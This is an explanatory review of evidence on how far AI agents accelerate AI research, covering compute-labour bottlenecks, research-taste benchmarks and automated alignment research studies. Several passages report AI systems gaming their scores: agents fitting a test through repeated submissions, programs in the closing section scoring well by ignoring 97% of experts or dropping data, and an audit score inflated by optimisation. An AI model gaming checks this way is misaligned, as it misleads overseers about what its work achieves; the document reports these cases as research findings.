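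Finding those improvements takes both researchers' labour and chips for their experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement, which is 4 to 9 times. Cotra also expects the easy ideas to run out sooner when progress is faster, and so estimates that labour has to speed up about 10 times, as if every researcher had ten working days in each calendar day.

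Kwa and Cotra agree that the gain shrinks between the researcher's work and the finished model, but they disagree about how much. Cotra notes that 10 is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the polls are too rough to confirm anything, and the 10 comes from squaring an uncertain number. If efficiency needs to improve only twice as fast, the same calculation gives 4, before any allowance for easy ideas running out.

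### Labour, chips and one awkward exponent

The weights in these calculations hide an assumption about how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. A more general formula makes it explicit:

X = (αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here C is experiment compute, L is coding labour, including the agents', and X is throughput, the amount of experimentation a company gets done. All three start at 1. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcer input limits throughput.

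Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1 and coding labour rises to 10. At ρ = −1, 10^ρ is 0.1, and the average of 1 and 0.1 is 0.55. Ten times the labour therefore produces 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times the throughput. At ρ = −0.155, it produces about 2.9 times the throughput. The table shows how the gap between the two results widens as labour grows.

| Coding labour | Throughput at ρ near 0 | Throughput at ρ = −0.155 | Throughput at ρ = −1 |
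|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 87 | 2 |

With twice the labour, the three columns are nearly the same, so forecasters can't learn much about which one is right from the years when AI companies grew by hiring people. With a hundred times the labour, research becomes between two and almost seven times as fast, depending on ρ.

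METR's estimate gives a little evidence against the last column. If Cotra is right that a doubling of overall progress requires efficiency to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then ρ = −1 with equal weights would make the doubling impossible, however many agents Anthropic used. But agents may also have raised the value of each chip, without changing ρ, by helping researchers choose better experiments or by finding ways to run the same experiments on fewer chips.

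### When human judgement becomes more valuable

Economists call two things complements if one becomes more valuable when the other gets cheaper, as printers do when ink gets cheaper, and substitutes if it becomes less valuable. Code and chips are complements. At ρ = −1, doubling the chips at the start would have raised throughput by a third. After coding labour has grown tenfold, doubling them raises throughput by 83%, because so much code is waiting to run.

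For the same reason, human judgement can become more valuable when code takes less work to write. Imagine a team with 1,000 ideas, 50 of which would turn out to be useful. Before it has agents, the team can write the code for 20 trials a month, although it has enough chips to run 100. A researcher who picks ideas at random finds one useful idea a month on average. A researcher with good taste, whose picks are right one time in five, finds four, which is three more.

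Now agents can write the code for all 1,000 ideas, but the team still has only enough chips for 100 trials. The random picker finds five useful ideas and the good picker finds 20. The difference has grown to 15, even though nobody's taste has improved. Good taste is more valuable now because the team can use it on more trials.

This depends on chips being scarce. With enough chips to test all 1,000 ideas in a month, both researchers would find all 50, and the order of the trials would make no difference. Most companies have far too few chips for that, since a single large trial can use as much compute as a hundred small ones. A reader who commented on Kwa's note said that their product development team can now test more ideas for less money, but finds good ones about as often as before.

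Some human skills were substitutes for agents from the start. A colleague who could repair anybody's broken script was very useful when repairs took days. Fewer people now come to office hours at OpenAI, which suggests that this skill has lost much of its value there, even though it takes years to learn and requires a lot of judgement. Whether a skill gains or loses value therefore depends on what agents can do and has little to do with how difficult the skill is for people.

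The same could happen to research taste. Suppose an AI system learns to pick trials and finds 18 useful ideas from 100 of them. The good researcher's advantage then shrinks from 15 ideas to two. If the system finds 25, the team gets five fewer ideas a month by letting the researcher choose. In both cases, good choices are worth more to the company than before, but the AI system makes them instead of a person.

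### Does AI 2027 ignore the bottlenecks?

Critics often object that forecasts of very fast AI progress leave all this out. They raise the objection most often against AI 2027, a scenario that five forecasters published in April 2025, in which a fictional company's AI agents take over its research. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a critique inspired by the scenario, disputes that technical skill is the main driver of progress. It argues that competition between companies was probably the biggest driver in 2025 and that AI development is still a very human problem. If that is right, a company could gain an enormous number of coders and make surprisingly little extra progress.

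In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI company in March 2027 has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. But its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding labour has diminishing returns and other bottlenecks slow the work. The company also keeps its human engineers, partly because research taste has been hard to train into the agents.

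So the disagreement is about how much the bottlenecks limit research and whether AI can ease them. Kwa notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, assumes something similar to Cobb-Douglas for labour and compute. That assumption is close to the first column of the table, where more labour always helps. A critic who accepts the last column would expect the speedup to level off at about twofold.

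Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined two obstacles to rapid acceleration. A fixed amount of compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of models may take months to train. Amdahl's law applies to the training time too. If a company spends three months on research and three months on training, instant research would only halve the cycle.

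Forethought thinks both obstacles would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI systems that find such algorithms could get more from the same chips and shorten training. This is plausible, but it relies on efficiency gains from small trials carrying over to the largest runs, where ideas often fail.

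So far the bottlenecks have not held Anthropic below the pace of the AI 2027 scenario. Mowshowitz puts METR's estimate several months ahead of it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so it is hard to know how much to rely on the finding.

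A doubling is also far short of the scenario's later months, when progress in algorithms reaches about 50 times the normal speed. The fictional company gets from four times to 50 because its AI systems become better than any human at research itself, including choosing what to try, and not because it adds more coders. Even then, a shortage of chips for experiments slows them down.

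## Are people still better at designing and interpreting experiments?

On small research problems with a clear score, the best AI model now designs experiments at least as well as human experts, and probably better. People still seem to be better at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. No published test compares people and AI on experiments as large as the ones AI companies run.

All of this concerns experimental taste. In the data-filter example, the researcher already has a week to spend on the forum threads and now has to use it well.

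### A researcher who can't write code

Most tests of research ability measure taste and programming together. If an agent does badly, it may have chosen a poor experiment or written bad code for a good one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two skills by dividing the work between a Researcher and a Coder.

The Researcher, either a human expert or the AI model under test, describes experiments in ordinary language and interprets the results, but can't write or run experiment code. The Coder is always the same agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It writes the code, runs the experiment and reports what happened, without knowing whether it is working for a person or a model.

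Two other AI models enforce the division. One rejects any proposal that contains code or, like a request for just "a better filter", is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other sends back any report in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to try next. The division doesn't seem to hurt models' performance, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it wrote and ran its own code.

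The eight tasks include choosing pre-training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can train on the answers, but they published a similar task that they did not use. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The Coder trains a small model on the selection. The score is how well that model predicts good-quality text, with every language counting equally.

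The pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share and filter nothing, which means repeating the Zulu pages more than four times. This probably won't produce the best model, but it gives the Researcher a baseline for comparing every later filter.

Each attempt can use one H100, an Nvidia GPU for training AI models, for up to 40 hours. Only the time when the GPU is busy counts, so the Researcher has more time to think, but the whole attempt can last no more than 120 hours. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time and sees a score after each, but the final result comes from separate test data that it never sees.

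Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. The experts had the same budget and Coder as the models, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

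### Measuring taste in GPU hours

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert uses all 40 GPU hours on a task and a model reaches the expert's final score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2.

If the model never gets that far, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the model ends its 40 hours with a score that the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Each model tries each task six times, and Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers so that a 2 and a 0.5 combine to give 1.

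On these tasks, a multiplier of 2 helps as much as a chip that runs twice as fast. Having two chips is different, because someone running two experiments at once can't use the result of one to plan the other.

Once a model has passed the expert's best score, comparing it directly with the expert doesn't measure any further improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result to the human scale.

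They tested 20 models released since 2023, and the table gives the results for six of them. A final score of 1 means the model matched the best expert, and 0 means it did no better than a deliberately weak starting solution.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
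| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1 | | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 is like getting as far in about 17 hours as the best expert got in 40. The interval is wide because results differ enormously from task to task, so the true lead could be slight or more than fourfold. The intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include 1, so neither is clearly ahead of the experts.

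The human standard is demanding because it takes the best of several people's attempts at each task, while a model's figure averages all its attempts. A typical expert would therefore have scored below 1. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the Coder and the chip, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary.

### A large lead in speed and a small one in results

The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, with an interval of 1.7 to 5 months. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than any single model's multiplier, because an unrepresentative task tends to shift all the models' multipliers together.

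Final scores have grown much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023 with no clear sign of a recent speedup. Opus 5.5 finishes only 14% ahead of the best expert.

A small lead in results can produce a large lead in speed, because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert works for 40 hours and makes 90% of their progress in the first 15. A model that is 11% ahead of the expert at every hour reaches the expert's final score after 15 hours, so its speed multiplier is 40/15, or about 2.7.

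Which figure matters more depends on what a company does with the time it saves. If dozens of similar problems are waiting, finishing each one in less than half the time frees a lot of chips. If the company has one problem and wants the best possible answer, Opus 5.5's is slightly better than a good expert's.

### Was the improvement real?

The experts were better than the models at judging whether a result meant anything. In the attempts Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human researchers used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between runs of the same recipe. They later ignored any single improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the score would change.

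Suppose three runs with the old filter give maths scores of 40.5, 41 and 42.5. A score of 42 with a new filter falls within that range, so it isn't yet evidence of an improvement. But a researcher who ran the old filter only once, and happened to get 40.5, would see a gain of 1.5 points and might base the next five experiments on it.

Repeating runs uses up GPU hours, and Fable 5.1 did about as well as the best experts without repeating many. Repeating them may help less in TasteVal than at an AI company, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks whose scoring has little noise. A company that mistakes a lucky result for progress might put a useless change into a training run that takes months.

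The experts also worked in smaller steps. The best human attempts involved about 49 proposals each, usually changing one thing at a time, and the experts cancelled about five experiments after starting them. Fable 5.1 made about 24 proposals, put several training runs in each, and seldom cancelled one unless there was a bug. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a result, and stopping a hopeless run saves compute.

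People also monitored the Coder more closely. Researchers could question an AI assistant about what the Coder was doing, and the experts asked a median of 28 questions per attempt. About a third of the model attempts included no questions, and the median for the rest was four. It is unclear whether the extra questions helped.

Agents can also read too much into real results. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, while people helped only with logistics. A human expert criticized one of the papers for generalizing from limited experiments, calling this "a huge leap". The agent recognized a similar weakness in its final review of its own work, where it noted that finding nothing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't prove there is nothing to find.

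### When nobody supplies a score

TasteVal normally gives the Researcher a reliable score after every experiment. Real research problems often have no such score, so someone must first decide how to measure progress. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a harder version that hid the scoring rule and gave no scores along the way.

Without a score, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12, roughly level with the experts, to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The experts only did the normal version, with a score, and would presumably have been slower without one too, so the 0.54 doesn't show that Opus 5.0 is half as efficient as people under the same conditions. With just four tasks, the drops could also be due to chance. It is still an open question whether people cope better than models when the goal is unclear.

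Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often built them from public datasets that resembled the hidden data it expected. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score poorly. In the data-filter example, this would be like testing the new model on more threads from the same forums, where it might do very well without being any better at other maths. Opus 5.0 seems to have understood this problem better, and understanding it is a large part of experimental taste.

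### No inventions from models or people

Jaffe and Sherburn also wanted to know how original the solutions were. They took 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, and had an AI model search the literature and sort them into four classes:

- *Tuned*: a known recipe with different settings, such as a published filter with a stricter cutoff.
- *Composed*: a new combination of published parts, such as one group's spam filter with another group's way of ordering the pages.
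- *Modified*: a solution that changes the structure of at least one published part.
- *Invented*: a solution with at least one part that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was an invention, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments, including failed ones, from the models' most successful attempts. Most of the weaker submissions were tuned, and most of the stronger ones were composed. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released in 2026.

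The experts didn't invent anything either, so this isn't a clear human advantage. Of their submissions, 20% tuned existing methods, 72% combined them and 8% modified them. These tasks seem to mainly reward combining known methods skilfully, and 40 GPU hours leaves little time to develop a new one.

The absence of inventions matters more for whether the three-month doubling time will continue. Jaffe and Sherburn think the models have mostly improved at tuning settings and adapting existing methods. If further gains on a problem depend on new ideas, progress could slow, and TasteVal gives no evidence that models can supply them.

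### How close is this to a company's research?

TasteVal's example task is a lot like the data-filter problem, but the small model is the final product. The task therefore leaves out one of the hardest parts of the problem, which is judging whether a gain in a small model will carry over to a very large one.

The tasks also give unusually fast feedback, with scoring typically taking less than ten minutes. Everything fits on a single chip, and the Researcher doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that these conditions may make the models look more capable than they are. They also chose the problems in advance, so the results don't show whether a model would have picked ones worth solving.

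Other features of the study may have limited the models' performance. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to get the best out of each model, and spent about a thirtieth as much on an attempt by Opus 5.5 as on one by an expert. When they made Opus 5.0 think much more between experiments, it began to write down numerical predictions before it saw the results and to list the conditions under which it would stop a run. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

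The monitor rejected more than five of the experts' proposals per attempt, usually for leaving out details, compared with about one every two attempts for Opus 5.5. These rejections probably didn't matter much, because they used no GPU hours and the experts had far fewer by the end.

A bigger difference from normal work is that the experts had no AI help with their thinking. TasteVal compares them with AI working alone, but at most AI companies the realistic alternative to an agent working alone is a person working with one.

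### Moments when researchers went wrong

Anthropic has tested experimental taste under much more realistic conditions, using its own researchers' work. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session, Anthropic found a point where the researcher chose a direction that led the work off course for a while.

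Various Claude models then read the session up to that moment and suggested a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, the best of April 2026, 64% of the time.

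This is reasonable evidence that the models improved, because they all faced the same moments. The gain is about 17 of the 129. But it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the researcher chose badly at every one of these moments. A model with worse judgement overall could still suggest improvements to many of those choices.

Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, to check that the judge didn't simply favour Claude. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which suggests that it didn't. The result also shows how much the models' score depends on which moments are chosen.

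Suppose one in five of a researcher's decisions is a detour and the rest are strong, and that the same model has the better suggestion for 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong decisions. The model would then have the better suggestion about 29% of the time overall (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). More than two thirds of the researcher's decisions would have to be detours for that figure to exceed half. This is a rough estimate, because real sessions also include many middling decisions that belong in neither group.

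The judge also had evidence that the researcher's direction had gone badly, but no comparable evidence about Claude's suggestion, because nobody had tried it. Chan and colleagues correctly say that AI systems sometimes beat human experts, but the test they cite as an example used occasions that Anthropic had selected because the experts were easiest to beat.

Researchers could still apply this result by asking Claude for an alternative before they spend a day on a doubtful lead. But detours are only obvious afterward, and when the work is going well, the researcher's own plan is usually better than Claude's.

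### Bugs that people had already solved

A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the opposite bias. It consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. That was a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability at AI self-improvement.

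Debugging research requires more judgement than fixing a program that crashes. In the data-filter example, the script that grades the maths test might reject every answer written as a fraction. Both models would still train normally and get a score. The researcher would have to notice that the new model's score was suspiciously low and think to check the grading before blaming the forum threads.

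OpenAI's test also includes six tasks about misbehaviour in models and faults in their training environments. OpenAI's researchers found these problems in real experiments, and the model being tested has to rediscover them without being told what to look for. OpenAI sees debugging as a possible early sign of wider research ability, since it often requires searching through a lot of information but not building anything new.

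The failures show that experienced people can still solve some problems that GPT-6 can't, but not that people are better at debugging overall. The test includes only bugs that somebody eventually fixed, so the human success rate is 100% by construction. It can't include any bugs that GPT-6 would find but OpenAI's researchers never did. A fairer comparison would collect bugs before anyone had solved them and give each one to both a researcher and a model.

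### Predicting results without running the experiment

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out can skip the hopeless ones. This is one of the few parts of experimental taste where people and AI have been tested on the same questions. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The task was to pick the idea that had done better on a set of benchmarks.

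They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers from before a cutoff date. They also recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs. The AI system judged 29 of these pairs correctly (64.4%). The experts' majority vote was correct on 22 (48.9%), no better than tossing a coin.

Wen and colleagues also picked out the expert who had done best on each topic, which they could only do once they knew the answers. These experts got 27 of the 45 pairs right, two fewer than the system. With so few pairs, that difference could easily be chance. The system's lead over the majority vote is more convincing, especially as the system also got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs.

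But the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, reading summaries of other people's ideas. Someone who has worked on a problem for months knows which tricks have already failed and can run a small trial before deciding. The result is good evidence that experts are poor at judging ideas from a description, but much weaker evidence about how well they choose experiments in their own projects.

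The AI system's success came from its training on past results. Ordinary models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance even with the same search tool. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports the same pattern with a larger set of 11,488 pairs. A small model with 8 billion parameters got 77.1% of its test pairs right after training on such comparisons, while GPT-5 got 61.1% without that training.

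Newer models make useful predictions without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to solutions for eight data-science competitions. Five models then predicted how much each change would raise or lower the score. The best, Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results.

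From this, Bansal and colleagues estimate that picking the idea Opus 5.5 rates highest would give about 70% of the gain over an average idea that the best available idea would give. That could save a lot of compute. But every model underestimated large changes, including the big improvements researchers most want to find. Accuracy also varied by task. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 94% of the variation on a task about toxic comments and 39% on one about identifying dog breeds.

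The 82% may overstate performance in real research. Half of the proposals were meant to make the score worse, and harmful changes are probably easier to spot among those than among ideas that someone hopes will work. No people made predictions for comparison, so the study can't show whether an expert would have done better.

Some of what looks like good taste in a senior researcher may be memory of how hundreds of earlier experiments turned out. Agents can use records of past experiments too. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took experience from three projects that train open language models, gave it to a model, and had the model choose between experiments for a fourth project. The added experience cut the model's selection regret (how far its choices fell short of the best available) by 78%. Across 13 models, adding research knowledge could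 help more than switching to a different model or having it reason for longer. If this holds more widely, a company could give agents part of its researchers' advantage just by keeping good records of failed experiments.

Agents have been less successful at ranking experiments they propose themselves. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models recent papers about language technology and had them propose small follow-up experiments in groups of five. The agents forecast the results and ranked the experiments in each group. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and AI auditors judged the results.

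The agents' top choices matched the experiment the auditors valued most, and did so more often than random picks would have. But Kanke found no evidence that these choices were better than taking whichever experiment the agent had written down first. The agents' forecasts were also not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the proposals. Kanke didn't ask any people to rank the experiments, so we don't know whether an expert would have done better than taking the first one written down.

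## Are people still better at choosing problems and finding new ideas?

People still choose the problems at AI companies, but there is little evidence that they choose better than AI systems would. When someone gives them a problem and a way to score the answers, AI agents can find better methods than experienced researchers.

Kanke points to an early 2026 METR risk assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no sign that any company depended on agents to decide what to research or how to spend its budget. People may be better at these decisions, or companies may not want to hand them over.

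### Why good choices are hard to score

TasteVal can give a person and a model the same task and compare their scores. Comparing how well they choose a task is much harder. Suppose the researcher spends a week on the forum threads and the maths score goes up by a point. Whether the week was well spent depends on what the researcher would have found by working on something else, such as duplicate pages, and nobody will ever know that. The full benefit also takes months to appear, because the filter has to work in a large model first. Even then, colleagues could disagree about whether a point in maths is worth more than a cheaper training run.

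Asking experts to rate proposals is quicker but unreliable. In earlier research that Kanke cites, experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out.

Most studies therefore test something narrower. Some give people and agents the same problem and scoring metric, then compare the methods they come up with. Others check whether agents make the same choices as human researchers, which assumes that the human choices were good.

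### Can a weak model teach a strong one?

The most impressive result on a fixed problem comes from a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. To study this with today's models, researchers use a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The problem is to find a training method that makes the stronger model much better than the small one.

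Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the project in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better, and their score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap between the two, and one that scores 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

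Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents proposed their own methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings with one another.

The comparison was tilted in the agents' favour. They had 800 hours between them, while two people working eight-hour days for a week have about 112. The researchers were tuning existing methods rather than trying to invent one. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so part of their gain probably came from fitting the test. But the agents' best method also worked on problems they had not practised on. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human result. The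 second-best method recovered 0.75 in maths but made coding worse.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems. The model improved by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the one described in the full report had recovered only 0.78 of the gap, so the best method may not have been tested at that scale. The researchers suspect they applied the tested method badly, because they tried only the simplest way of getting the large model's own assessment of each answer. They also found that the agents tend to exploit features of the models and data they use to develop their ideas.

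People chose the problem, the models, the data and how to score the results. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. A list of nine vague directions takes little work to write, but it was a valuable human contribution.

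The researchers' sense of what would work was less useful, as agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of taste. That is plausible here, because each training run took less than two hours, but much less so for a company's main training run, where nobody can afford to try a hundred ideas.

### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

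In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each method in about half an hour on a single GPU.

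Three to five public tests measured each kind of misbehaviour. The agents' best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The rules excluded any method that clearly damaged a model's maths, knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. But the researchers never saw how their ideas scored, so they couldn't improve them, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For that reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

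The most striking result was on deception, where the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%. But Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas helped the agents. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. However, every agent could read the same survey of published research, so none worked without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used one published technique. One more suggestion from an expert seems to add little on a well-studied problem, but it may add more on a problem that nobody has written about.

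The researchers' ideas were also no more original than the agents', at least according to an AI judge. On sycophancy, the judge gave the human ideas a novelty score of 36 and the agents' winning method 39. When Chen and colleagues told the agents to reject ideas that weren't novel enough, the winning method's score rose to 64 without hurting its results on the tests it was designed for. It did worse in a separate audit, but a similar run on power-seeking produced a method that did much better.

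The follow-up also came closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, and after 60 hours that version scored 65% on an audit of all ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65% is probably inflated.

People had again decided what counted as misbehaviour. A new kind of failure has no test yet, so these agents would have nothing to work on until somebody noticed the failure and found a way to measure it.

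### Different choices or worse ones?

Other studies leave the problem more open and compare the agents' choices with those of successful researchers. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used 152 papers that ICLR, a major machine learning conference, had selected for talks. It split each paper into three stages, which gave 456 attempts. At each stage, the agent started from what the human team had done so far.

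| Stage | What the agent received | What it had to produce | Similarity to the human version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | The paper's references and a broad direction, such as "Agent Safety" | A problem, a gap in earlier work, a motivation and a method | 0.29 |
| Experiments | The human team's idea | A plan for testing it | 0.36 |
| Writing | The idea, the plan and the findings | A paper | 0.65 |

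An AI judge scored similarity using a checklist drawn from the human version, where 1 means everything matched. The 0.29 score is for the closest idea an agent proposed for each paper, and the average over all its ideas was 0.15. Even in the closest ideas, the agents fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the problem but only 12% of those about the method.

These scores don't show that the agents chose badly. Another good research team, given the same references, would probably have written a different paper too. Si and colleagues didn't test how well people can reconstruct each other's decisions, and an idea better than the original could have scored zero. Most of the tests also used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make sure the papers weren't in its training data.

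Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) do include a human baseline in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, then compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers people published in 2026. On a combined measure of how closely problems, motivations, approaches and plans match, the human papers scored 11% to 14% against one another. The AI proposals' score against the human papers was about 18% of that level. So researchers seldom had the same idea as each other, and the models had the same idea as a researcher even less often.

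In both studies, the problems the agents chose were closer to people's choices than the methods they chose. This counts somewhat against the view that people's advantage lies in choosing problems, but problems are broader than methods and so easier to match. The 2026 papers also resembled one another more in their problems than in their methods.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the unusual proposals were worse by asking eleven experienced reviewers to rate 192 documents, half AI proposals and half human papers, without saying which were which. The AI proposals averaged 39 out of 100 overall, and the human papers 49. The gap was largest in how likely the reviewers thought an idea was to succeed. On this measure, proposals that resembled a human paper scored 15 points below those papers, while proposals with no human counterpart scored 26 points below the unmatched human papers. The gap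 in overall rating was 11 points for both groups.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unusual proposals were weaker ideas, not missed opportunities. This is the best evidence so far that people choose better, but it isn't strong. The reviewers guessed correctly that AI had written 86% of the proposals, which may have influenced their ratings. Published papers are also a favourable sample of human ideas, because researchers rarely publish the ones that failed. In the previous section's test of competing ideas, experts did no better than chance at predicting which would work.

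The six models were also not the strongest available. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of them, was rated higher than the human papers for soundness and contribution but lower for likely success. Llama 4 Scout matched the largest number of human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, so similarity to human work is a poor guide to quality.

Kanke tested stronger models, and AI judges considered 194 of their 415 proposed experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 5% opened a new direction, and 44% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written after reading only the original paper. For one paper, the four larger models all started with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or in teams. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. Kanke had no human proposals for comparison, and many researchers' follow-ups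 are obvious too.

### What a well-stated problem contains

The agents that did best all started from a problem that somebody had stated precisely. Research on computer systems shows how much work it can take to state one. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, used AI to improve the algorithms that run databases, networks and data centres. The AI writes a program, a simulator usually scores it, and the better programs become the starting point for the next attempts. On most of ten problems, the results matched or beat the best human designs, within hours and for no more than $30 each.

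One problem was to save money by renting spare cloud computers, which are cheap but which the provider can take back at any time. Besides this goal, the researchers had to specify that every job must meet its deadline, how long a switch between computers takes, and which records of past availability to test on. When they used records with only one pattern of availability, the resulting programs did worse on other patterns.

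An AI can score well without solving the problem if researchers leave out a necessary condition. In one case, the AI had to spread work evenly over the GPUs that run a model made of many specialized parts, called experts. One program got an excellent score by giving no weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy running. In another case, a program for sending data between clouds cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data.

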